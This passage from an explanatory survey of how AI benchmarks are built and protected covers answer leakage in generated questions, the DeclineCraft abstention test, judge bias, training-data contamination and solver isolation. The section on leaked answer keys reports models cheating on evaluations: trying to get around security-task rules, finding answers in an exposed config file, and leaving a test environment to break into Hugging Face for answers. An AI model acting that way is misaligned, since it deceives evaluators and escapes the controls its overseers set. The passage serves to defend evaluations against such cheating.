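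Gemma 4, a model from another family, checked for leaks and counted any concrete answer as one, right or wrong. Of the one-call drafts that Lean accepted, 158 contained an answer, and 73 of those answers were false. The true answer therefore appeared in 85 drafts, about 39% of those accepted. A false answer instead turns the problem into a request to prove something untrue.

### The effect on fidelity

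A draft counted as faithful if Lean accepted it and Gemma approved its meaning in all four checks. Separating the stages lowered the share of faithful drafts from 40.0% to 29.7%. Part of the fall is real, since Lean accepted 62% of the separate-stage drafts, compared with 73% without separation. But Gemma's instructions included examples that favoured stating the answer, and 72% of its rejections of separate-stage drafts were for leaving the answer open. If inserted answers count as failures, separation raised the success rate from 11.3% to 29.7%.

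Hirtz and colleagues conclude that the separation, rather than the wording of the prompt, prevents guessing. They have strong evidence that the four stages work, but the reason is less certain. The first stage tells the model to state that a solution exists instead of giving an answer, whereas the one-call instruction, as they describe it, consists only of prohibitions. The four stages also used about three times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Testing a single call with the same positive instruction would help show how much the separation contributes.

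### From formal statements to test questions

The 71.7% figure is a poor estimate of how often models leak answers when they write ordinary test questions. A theorem has to assert something, which encourages the model to supply an answer, while "find *n*" is already a complete question in English. The rate also depends on the problems. One-call translation leaked an answer in 21.7% of drafts on 175 olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof of a stated claim.

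The weakness of prohibitions probably carries over. Holtzman and West found it in a very different task, where the guesser identified Opus 4.6's secret word 78% of the time whether or not the prompt told Opus to keep it secret.

Keeping the answer out doesn't guarantee a useful question. Suppose the problem is to find all real numbers *x* with *x*² − 4 = 0, and it is translated as the claim that some set contains exactly the solutions. A solver can prove this by naming "the set of all *x* with *x*² − 4 = 0", without finding 2 and −2. Hirtz and colleagues propose requiring an explicit list. A test in plain English needs a similar rule if its rubric would otherwise accept a restatement of the question.

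### Blind drafting at Bench Labs

A small project places looser limits on the models that write its ordinary quiz questions. According to Bench Labs' *The 7-2026 generation*, these models have no tools, no memory of earlier calls and no knowledge of the benchmark. Each call requests only a number of quiz items of one kind and difficulty, and a script assembles the test. The models therefore can't tailor items to the benchmark, though they can still have the answers to the questions they write.

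A model from a different family then answers every item outside maths without seeing the key, and Bench Labs drops the items that this model can't defend. For arithmetic, a program checks that a stored expression uses only numbers from the question and evaluates exactly to the key. The three resulting tests have 300 items each, with a record of which model drafted each item and how Bench Labs verified it.

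Having a second model answer blind is an easy way to catch wrong keys, as long as the two models don't make the same error. It doesn't catch questions whose wording gives away the answer. The second model is more likely to get those right, so they are more likely to stay in the test. The check also tends to remove correct questions that are too hard for the second model, which would be a serious problem in a test of the strongest solvers, though not in an easy quiz.

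## DeclineCraft and a different model for each step

Bench Labs divides its quiz-making between two model families. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses six models from four developers to write, check and grade a test of whether a model admits that it lacks an answer. The questions are about the video game *Minecraft*. The models answering them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the model's prompt.

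One question is how many armor points copper horse armor gives a horse. The developers added this item after the documents' cut-off date, so the correct response is to admit not knowing. Gemma 4 31B did so, noting that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Qwen3 32B answered that the item wasn't recognized in the game and would give 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B made up a value of 8. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's answer a premise denial and count it as wrong because the model couldn't rule out that the item had been added later.

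### Wiki pages before and after March 2025

A public wiki documents *Minecraft* and keeps a dated history of every page. Thakur and colleagues split the wiki's pages into two sets at 31 March 2025. The earlier set has the last version of each page up to that date, with 2,642 pages cut into 11,612 passages. Solvers can search only this set. The later set has 170 pages created between April 2025 and September 2026, and it supplies the facts for the unanswerable questions. It leaves out older pages that editors updated after the cut-off, because those pages would mix old facts with new ones.

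The split keeps new facts out of the search results, but a solver could have learned them in training. Of the 27 solvers, 16 have published knowledge cut-offs before the split and 11 have no published cut-off. Thakur and colleagues therefore ran a closed-book check on the unanswerable questions. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its knowledge ends in June 2024, before any of the later pages existed. It was presumably guessing from older rules of the game. The 11 models without a published cut-off scored no higher, so there is no sign that they had learned the new pages. However, a model that guesses less often than GPT-OSS could know a few of the new facts without exceeding its score.

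### How the copper armor question was made

1. The generator received three random passages from the earlier set and wrote a short scenario, in which a player on horseback prepares to jump a fence gate.
2. A program found the ten passages in the later set that were most similar to the scenario, dropped any technical ones, and picked at random from the best five. It picked one about copper horse armor.
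3. The generator compared this passage with the three closest passages in the earlier set and listed up to six facts that only the later passage contained. The program picked one at random: the armor gives 4 points.
4. The generator received the scenario, the fact and the passage, and wrote "If I equip copper horse armor, how many armor points will it provide?"
5. The verifier searched the earlier set, ten passages at a time, and confirmed that the passages neither stated the fact nor answered the question.

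For an answerable question, the target passage comes from the earlier set and the checks are reversed. The passages must contain the answer, and the scenario must not give it away.

Minecraft's release notes confirm that copper horse armor was new, but they list the 4 under "armor toughness", a separate property in the game. This discrepancy doesn't affect the abstention score, because the correct response is to abstain whatever the number is. That is an advantage over AutoBencher, where an error in the key makes the score wrong. Only the closed-book check uses the keys to unanswerable questions.

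The scenario makes abstaining harder because it causes the search to return related passages. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returns at least one of the passages the scenario is based on. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, the average rate of correct abstention among ten solvers rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

Some questions don't fit their scenarios, though. In one scenario, a flying player aims a firework at their own feet, and the question is "What are the distinct archetypes of the Sulfur Cube entity?" Mismatches are probably more common among unanswerable questions, because the program has only 712 later passages to choose from. A solver could learn to treat a mismatch as a hint to abstain.

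### Who does what

| Job | Model | What it sees | Also a solver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write scenarios, facts and questions | Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | Source passages, target fact | Yes |
| Verify questions | Gemma 4 31B | Scenario, question, target fact, earlier passages | Yes |
| Write reference answers | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Question, full source pages | No |
| Label responses as abstention, denial or answer | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Question, response | Yes |
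| Score accuracy | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Laguna S 2.1 | Question, reference answer, response | Gemma only |

Having a separate model write the reference answers is a useful step that AutoBencher lacks. DeepSeek works from the full wiki pages and isn't given the fact that Qwen extracted, so if Qwen misreads a passage, the mistake doesn't automatically carry over into the reference answer. However, DeepSeek was instructed never to refuse and to check details with a web search, but it had no search tool, so it may have filled gaps from memory.

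Each accuracy judge gives an answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and the final score is the mean of the three.

### Choosing the generator

If the unanswerable questions were phrased differently from the answerable ones, a solver could tell from the wording alone when to abstain. Thakur and colleagues chose their generator mainly to avoid this. They had three candidates each write up to 100 questions of each kind, with Laguna S 2.1 as the verifier. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart by their words, excluding words that appear in wiki page titles, such as item names. The classifier's score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

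| Generator | AUC | Drafts lost to format errors | Unanswerable questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 0.52 | 35 | 82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 33 | 87 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.65 | 194 | 78 |

The trial gives decent grounds for rejecting Qwen3 235B. It gives little basis for choosing between the other two, because a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance with fewer than 200 questions each. On the final 1,000 questions, Qwen3.5's AUC was 0.57, the same as Gemma's in the trial.

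A program also rejects questions that contain any term on a list, such as "new", "recently" or the name of a month. The generator's prompt does not include this list. In a pilot, adding it made the wording stiffer and raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73.

### Choosing the verifier

Laguna rejected none of 144 answerable drafts for lacking support in the earlier pages. Gemma 4 31B rejected 11 of 213, and Thakur and colleagues chose it as the stricter of the two. They report that the search found the source passage for 93.3% of the answerable questions Gemma accepted and 80.0% of those Laguna accepted.

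Gemma's strictness explains only a small part of that difference. Even if the search had missed the source of every rejected draft, removing those 5% of drafts would raise the rate only from 80% to about 84%. The two verifiers also checked different drafts, and Thakur and colleagues don't report whether Gemma's 11 rejections were correct.

Better evidence supports keeping the verifier separate from the generator. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had several models alter answerable questions so that a solver should refuse them, then had the same models check all the altered questions. On one of their two tests, models passed 91.0% of their own questions on average and 82.1% of one another's. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with 75.7% for its own questions and 97.3% in cross-checks.

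The verifiers also agreed poorly, with a kappa as low as 0.061, though high pass rates may have lowered that figure. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the questions that every verifier approved, whereas DeclineCraft uses one verifier.

### Errors that people caught

Thakur and colleagues then read all the unanswerable questions themselves and removed 21. These included questions about a "steel and fire striker", which doesn't exist in the game, and a creeper (a monster that explodes) wielding a diamond sword. They replaced each one with a spare that had passed the same checks, so the test still has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

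The verifier was unlikely to catch these mistakes, because it checks that the earlier pages don't contain the answer, and they never contain an answer about something the generator invented. These questions would also have distorted the scores, because a solver that correctly said an invented item didn't exist would have been marked wrong. Inventions should be rarer among the answerable questions, which people did not review in the same way, because the verifier has to find the answers to those questions in the pages.

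The reviewers kept questions that a solver could answer only by analogy, such as whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that iron tools accept. The response judge is instructed to count a guess by analogy as an attempted answer, even if the solver clearly labels it as a guess. This choice is debatable because a player might well find a labelled guess more useful than "I don't know".

### Results for 27 models

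Thirteen of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which makes 40 configurations. These are their averages:

| Document search | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 configurations. Letting the model ask for more passages significantly lowered that rate again in 30 configurations, with almost no gain in accuracy. Among open models, larger ones answered more accurately but were no better at abstaining.

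Without documents, turning on reasoning significantly lowered abstention in 8 of the 13 models. If premise denials count as abstentions, however, reasoning lowers the rate in only 3 models and raises it in 5. The findings about search depend less on how denials are counted, with averages of 49.5%, 70.2% and 63.9% for the three rows of the table. The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, which may have encouraged denials.

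The solvers are open models and smaller commercial ones, all released by April 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### The human check

Gemma 4 26B alone decides whether a response is an abstention or a denial. To check whether people would label the responses the same way, three final-year computer science and engineering students, classmates of the first author, independently marked the same 100 items. Seventy were responses to unanswerable questions, taken equally from the judge's three labels. The other 30 were attempts at answerable questions, taken equally from those the accuracy judges had scored low, middle and high. The students saw neither the solver's name nor the judges' verdicts.

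The response judge matched the majority of students on 96% of labels. The table gives the kappas, with 95% intervals in brackets. The kappa for accuracy is weighted so that a disagreement between 0 and 1 counts four times as much as one between 0 and 0.5.

| Comparison | Response labels (70 items) | Accuracy scores (30 items) |
|---|---|---|
| One student with another | 0.57 (0.45–0.68) | 0.42 (0.21–0.62) |
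| Judge or judges with one student | 0.74 (0.66–0.82) | 0.66 (0.50–0.79) |
| Judge with the students' majority | 0.93 (0.85–1.00) | Not reported |

The 96% is 67 of 70 responses, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 99%. Most disagreements between the judge and the students involved nine responses that said the answer was missing and then denied that the item existed. For seven of the nine, at least two students chose "denial", which matches the judge's instructions.

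The 0.66 comes from comparing one student with the average of three judges, while the 0.42 comes from comparing one student with another. Averaging cancels out some of the individual errors, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models grade accuracy better than the students do. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, gives a similar explanation for a similar gap, though there the averaged scores came from people.

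By a rough calculation, averaging could account for half of the gap. If weighted kappa behaves like a correlation and the graders' errors are independent, one student should agree with the average of three other students at 0.42/√((1 + 2 × 0.42)/3), or about 0.54. That is within the interval around 0.66, so the judges seem to do about as well as a panel of three students, and they may do better.

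In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, with a minimum of 30. Their test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human label per item with the model's and check whether overall agreement falls by more than a small margin. In their simulations, the test approved 88% of the models that were truly better than the human annotators when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200.

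By these standards, DeclineCraft's 70 response labels are a reasonable sample and its 30 accuracy scores are barely enough. Omar and colleagues also recommend such tests only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and the interval for the accuracy scores goes down to 0.21. Thakur and colleagues report agreement without running either test, although they have the data for both.

Samples like these can rule out a judge that is badly wrong overall, but they are far too small to show whether it favours particular solvers, since 70 responses spread over 27 models is only two or three per model. They also can't reveal errors that people and judges share, a limit that Omar and colleagues note applies to every test based on human labels. In DeclineCraft, the students and the judges both graded accuracy against DeepSeek's reference answers, so if a reference answer is wrong, they will tend to agree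 on the wrong score.

### Where the roles overlap

Unlike GroundEval's writer, Qwen3.5 receives the target fact when it writes a question. Its prompt forbids hints, but similar prohibitions worked poorly in the Sage experiment. Still, the closed-book scores suggest that Qwen3.5 didn't often reveal the answer. If it had, solvers without documents should have got more than 19.8% right.

The 27 solvers also include ten Qwen models and five Gemma models, and the generator, the verifier and the response judge are among these 15. The generator doesn't seem to have benefited from writing the questions. With one search and reasoning off, it abstained correctly 41.7% of the time, compared with 36.0% and 46.3% for the two most closely related models.

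Thakur and colleagues measured favouritism directly for the accuracy judges. They took the difference between one judge's score and the mean of the other two on the same answer, then compared this difference for the judge's own family and for all other models. Gemma 4 31B favoured Gemma models by 1.0 percentage point, and Qwen3.8 27B favoured Qwen models by 1.8. Averaging over three judges reduces the effect to about a third of that. (The comparison treats Google's Gemini models as unrelated to Gemma, which Google also makes.)

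They also rescored each solver without judges from its own family. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the original, but most of the change came from differences in how strictly the judges grade. Qwen3.8 27B grades harshly, so removing it raised the Qwen models' scores by 3.0 to 3.6 points. Using Laguna as the only judge would be a fairer check, because none of the solvers are from its family and all of them would be graded to the same standard. Thakur and colleagues found that the three judges rank the solvers almost identically, so Laguna's ranking would be much the same as the published one.

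The verifier, Gemma 4 31B, also took the test, and this overlap is more worrying. It kept an unanswerable question only if it judged that the earlier passages didn't answer it. When it takes the test with passages from the same pages, it will tend to make the same judgment and abstain, which counts as correct. Gemma 4 31B came first of the 40 configurations on a combined score that weights both kinds of question equally. The response judge, Gemma 4 26B, came second with reasoning off and third with reasoning on.

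The generator trial suggests that verifying the questions gave Gemma 4 31B no large advantage. Gemma abstained correctly on 84.1% of the 82 Qwen3.5 questions that Laguna had verified, and on 83.3% of the final set, which Gemma had verified itself. Because the trial sample is so small, the difference is uncertain by about 9 points either way.

Gemma 4 26B labelled the responses both times, including its own on the full test. To check its labels, Thakur and colleagues had Qwen3.8 27B and Llama 3.3 70B relabel 1,008 responses. Qwen agreed with Gemma on 92.8% of them and Llama on 86.8% (kappas of 0.89 and 0.80). As in the human check, most disagreements concerned responses in which the model declined to answer and then denied that the item existed. Qwen and Llama often counted these as abstentions, so the choice of judge affects the headline score most for models that respond this way.

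These agreement rates combine all the solvers, so they don't show whether Gemma 4 26B grades Gemma models more leniently. Comparing the three judges' labels separately for Gemma and other solvers would test this, and 1,008 responses are probably enough to detect a large preference.

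## Leaked answer keys and solver isolation

DeclineCraft's solvers can't look up the newer answers during the test, but many tests have no such barrier. A test needs to block these lookups and also guard against answers memorised in training. Cutting off the internet doesn't stop a solver from using a key it has memorised, and new questions don't help if it can open the file that holds the answers.

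### Test questions in the training data

A model can score highly on a test because it has memorised the test or because it is good at the subject. The method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes these explanations better than a score can. It works on base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been further trained to act as assistants.

1. The researchers give the model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark.
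2. The model answers, and they let it keep writing instead of stopping it there.
3. A base model tends to continue with more questions in the same format. A program compares these with the rest of the benchmark, leaving out anything that was in the prompt.

A model that writes out a long test question it wasn't given, along with the correct answer, was almost certainly trained on that question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. After solving problem 66, it wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order with their reference solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original.

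The study counts matches at three levels. The first requires the whole question. The second also requires whatever comes with the question, such as the answer options or a passage to read, and the third requires the reference answer as well. Differences in capitals and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase never counts. These are third-level rates for four base models on six of the 20 benchmarks:

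| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

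The true rates are probably higher, because a model can learn an answer without writing the question out word for word, and the comparison can't find reworded or translated copies. On MMLU, the model also had to stop after 256 tokens, which leaves room for only a few questions.

The third and strictest level can miss many leaks, as the HumanEval+ results show. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of its questions, yet only 6.1% counted as leaked at the third level, because the solutions ERNIE wrote were usually not the ones stored in HumanEval+. A model can still answer from memory if it has memorised a different correct solution. The zeros for MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence that the training data was clean.

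Matches can also be false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. All four models matched 12.6% to 14.4% of it, and the study doesn't treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

Assistants may have learned hidden test rules as well. The same study tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 computer tasks whose instructions omit the grading rules. An automatic judge found that the model stated at least one such rule on nine tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In a separate trial, the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on harmonizing a melody. It gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task mentions none. This is weaker evidence than a copied misspelling, since music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice.

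### How much memorised items raise a score

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated each model's average over the 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. (About a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3 comes from WinoGrande, so it probably has nothing to do with leaks.)

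This correction is too harsh because it assumes the model couldn't have answered any leaked item on its own. The correction lowers ERNIE's OpenBookQA score from 98.6% to 14.2%, but DeepSeek scored 95.8% on that benchmark with no matches.

A fairer approach is to compare ERNIE's accuracy on leaked items with its accuracy on the rest. On GPQA, the reported percentages imply that ERNIE correctly answered 118 of 155 leaked items (76%) and 147 of the 293 others (50%). Memorisation probably added about nine points to its GPQA score. The gap is about six points on GSM8K and less than two on OpenBookQA.

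If only unmatched items counted on every benchmark, ERNIE would average about 84 and still come first. That estimate is too generous, since some of those items may be memorised too. The recalculated ranking is a good reason to distrust ERNIE's original score, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

### Answers found during the test

Solvers with web access can find published test questions on exam-preparation sites, in forums and in copies of the benchmark. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks and checked the pages it opened. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page with the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On the other five, the rate was between 0.9% and 7.7%.

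The agent got about 95% of those 507 questions right and about 85% of the others. If it would otherwise have done equally well on both groups, the leaks raised its MedMCQA score by roughly 2.5 points.

The largest score inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They seem to get that figure by comparing the agent's overall score, 24.8%, with its 20.8% on questions for which no search result linked to a suspicious site. But the list of suspicious sites includes general ones such as GitHub, and the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, and those three can change the score by at most two points.

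A high leak rate can have little effect on a score if the solver can already answer the questions correctly. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical licensing test. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Anthropic's results suggest a similarly small effect on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.87 points instead of 0.24, overstating the effect of the leaks here too.

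For a single agent, the new check found three cases that an earlier one had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This small drop doesn't measure the total effect of leaks, because the earlier check was already in use.

The low rates that Hamin and Edelman reported for coding and security tests are averages over many models, most of which never found an answer. CAISI, the US government centre where they work, gives the counts behind these rates. On the security test Cybench, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, o3 used newer versions of the code in two of 498 tasks, or 0.4% of its runs, compared with 0.1% for all five models together.

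CAISI also found that agents had discovered a Cybench answer in a configuration file left accessible to them. Blocking internet access would not have prevented this.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In newer tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules of security tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for test answers.

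### What isolation requires

| Requirement | In practice |
|---|---|
| Key out of reach | Keep the key on a separate system and grade there after the solver has finished |
| No shared memory or files | Give each run a new workspace, and store the generator's drafts and the judge's notes elsewhere |
| Restricted network | Work offline, or allow only the sites that the task needs |
| Reviewed logs | Check how the solver reached its answers, including the correct ones |
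| New items | Write questions about facts that appeared after the solver's training data ends |

Removing the answer file isn't always enough. A software repository's history can contain later versions of the code that include the fix the solver is supposed to make. The judge's comments can also leak the key. If a judge writes "wrong, the answer is 1947" in a shared folder, a solver that gets a second attempt can read it.

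How much network access to allow depends on the test. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests run fully offline, while security tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. A test of web search can't run offline. Anthropic blocks pages known to leak answers, but a blocklist misses pages that nobody has found yet. A fixed collection of documents is safer and gives every solver the same material, but the test then no longer covers searching the live web.

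The collection still needs checking against the questions. Valyu, an agent that appears to use curated sources, opened no leaking pages on 100 MedQA questions, but Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed.

Log review catches leaks that the other measures miss. At CAISI, several models read the logs and people check what the models flag. The models were more reliable when they also had the intended solution, because they could then tell when a solver had taken a different route. Giving them the solution creates another copy of the key to protect, so CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request. Outsiders often can't review commercial agents this way, because the agents show only a final answer and some links.

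The instructions also need to match the rules. CAISI's earlier prompt for Cybench didn't tell models not to look up solutions online. A solver that looked them up made the score less meaningful, but it hadn't disobeyed an instruction.

For coding tests, CAISI suggests adding checks that the solver can't see, which can expose code written only to pass the visible ones. This works only if the hidden checks stay out of training data, and the Kimi results suggest that they sometimes don't.

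### Closed-book checks and SeedRG

If a solver answers a question correctly in a closed-book check, without the material it is supposed to need, the question is a poor test of how well the solver uses that material.

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, from May 2026, builds this check into a question generator called SeedRG. RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, the method that DeclineCraft's solvers use. SeedRG takes an existing question and its supporting text and maps the chain of facts that leads to the answer. It then replaces the names in the question, text and answer with unfamiliar ones of the same type. For example, "Hurlingham Reggae Band" becomes "Mellow Vibes Harmony", and the question is still about the nationality of the band's lead singer.

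Next, SeedRG checks that the chain of facts still has the same structure. It also asks a model the new question three times without the text. If any response contains the answer, SeedRG rejects the question and tries other names.

For comparison, the researchers had a model write new questions directly, with an instruction to make them impossible to answer without the text. These are the shares that GPT-5 answered correctly without it:

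| Source of the seed questions | Original questions | Written directly | SeedRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 63% | 39% | 11% |
| QASC | 75% | 32% | 14% |

Across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range was 18–53% for directly written questions and 1–17% for SeedRG's. An instruction to avoid familiar facts was again much less effective than a procedure that removes them. The 14% for QASC may not reflect any knowledge, because QASC questions have eight options and random guessing would get 12.5% right.

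A low closed-book score doesn't guarantee a good question, because a broken question also produces a low score. Given the correct text, GPT-5 answered only 43% of SeedRG's HotpotQA questions, compared with 84% of the originals. Some of that drop is expected, because GPT-5 already knew many of the original answers. But replacing the names may also have left some questions without a clear answer. The closed-book check therefore needs an open-book counterpart, in which a solver gets the right text and should succeed.

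The result of the check also depends on the solver. GPT-4o-mini generated SeedRG's questions, and a stronger solver may have learned facts that a weaker one hasn't, so evaluators should repeat the check for each new solver.

A correct answer given without the material also doesn't show where the answer came from. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 without tools answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. It could have memorised the test, learned the facts from other sources or guessed correctly. The continuation test can help identify memorisation, at least in base models.

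### New questions about familiar facts

A question written after the solver was trained can still ask about an older fact. For example, a question based on an article published yesterday for the anniversary of the first moon landing might ask who stepped out first. The solver may also be able to guess a new fact from older ones, as some of DeclineCraft's closed-book results suggest.

*LiveBrowseComp* is designed to prevent this. Its 335 questions were written by people, and each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the test was built. Reviewers searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones and dropped any question that didn't need recent information. The developers also avoided major news, which models may learn through later updates. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

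With web search, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People using web search solved about the same share of both tests, 31% and 30%. This is good evidence that existing knowledge helped the models on BrowseComp, because harder questions should have lowered the human score too.

However, only one clue has to be new, and the answer can be old. One sample question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a similar flaw in another program. The answer is 2020, which a solver could guess from a fairly short list of plausible years.

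New questions can also follow familiar patterns. SeedRG deliberately keeps the structure of its seed questions, so a solver trained on HotpotQA has practised the same steps with different names. This does little harm when comparing search methods that all use the same model, but it is a bigger problem when the score is meant to measure how well a model reasons about unfamiliar problems.

Changing a familiar task can reveal whether a solver depends on such patterns. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models may have overfitted to the originals, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. These explanations would be easier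 to tell apart if skilled programmers who knew neither version attempted both, as people did for BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp.

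## Silencer and whether question writers favour their own models

Isolating the solver can't remove the advantage a model has in answering questions it wrote. Even a fresh copy of the generator, with no access to the answer key or the drafts, will get questions on topics it knows, in phrasing that suits it, and with its own errors recorded as correct answers.

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the advantage a model has on tests it wrote itself, which they call self-bias, and tried to reduce it by combining tests written by several models.

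### How Silencer measures self-bias

A high score on a model's own test could simply mean that the test is easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. They do this for the model's own test and for a human-made test, then subtract:

*B* = *a*₁/*r*₁ − *a*₂/*r*₂

Here *a* is the model's accuracy and *r* is the reference models' average, while 1 refers to the model's own test and 2 to the human-made one. For example, a model might get 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, and 70% on the human-made test, where the average is also 70%. Its self-bias would be 1.10 − 1.00, or 0.10.

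Seven models wrote tests modelled on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used BenchMaker, the method from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*. The same seven models also answered the tests and served as the reference group.

| Generator | Self-bias, maths | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.092 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.058 | 0.11 |
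| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.021* | 0.006* |
| GPT-4o | 0.057 | 0.013* |
| QwQ-32B | 0.008* | −0.006* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.027* |

The asterisks mark models that a statistical check flagged for contamination on the human-made test. In both columns, every flagged result is lower than every unflagged one. The formula would produce this pattern if some models had memorised the human-made questions, because memorising them raises a model's relative score on that test, which lowers its self-bias. It also lowers the other models' relative scores, which raises their self-bias.

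The figures for individual models are therefore unreliable, but the average self-bias, 0.103 for maths and 0.058 for language understanding, is more reliable. The same seven models serve as solvers and reference models, so their relative scores on any one test always average 1, and the human-made test cancels out of the average self-bias. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for more than half of the maths total, and the other six models average only 0.056.

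### Topic, style and wrong keys

To separate the three sources of bias, Yuan and colleagues let the model control one part of the test at a time. They used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of people where the method called for new human work.

| Source of bias | Questions | Key | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human-made, reworded by the model | Human-made | 0.021 | 0.006 |
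| Topic | The model's own, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini's | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | Human-made | The model's own | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| All three | The model's own | The model's own | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong keys are clearly the largest source. Yuan and colleagues put their share at 67% in maths and 80% in language understanding, but these are shares of the sum of the three parts, which is larger than the total. The wrong-key figure may also be somewhat high, because a model might make more errors on the human-made questions than on questions it would write itself.

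Yuan and colleagues also prove that models, on average, agree more often with their own keys than with keys from a randomly chosen member of the group. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives the answer *y*. With *T* models, the average advantage of using one's own key is

(1/2*T*²) ΣᵢΣⱼΣ_y (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, and it grows as the models' answers diverge.

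The proof covers only the average, so a model that errs occasionally can still score lower on its own key than on a correct one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, independently on each attempt. It will match its own key 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but it would match a correct key 60% of the time. A model gains from errors that it makes consistently. If it gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, it will match its own key 82% of the time and a correct key only 10%.

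### Mixing several generators

Silencer uses between three and seven generators and works in four steps:

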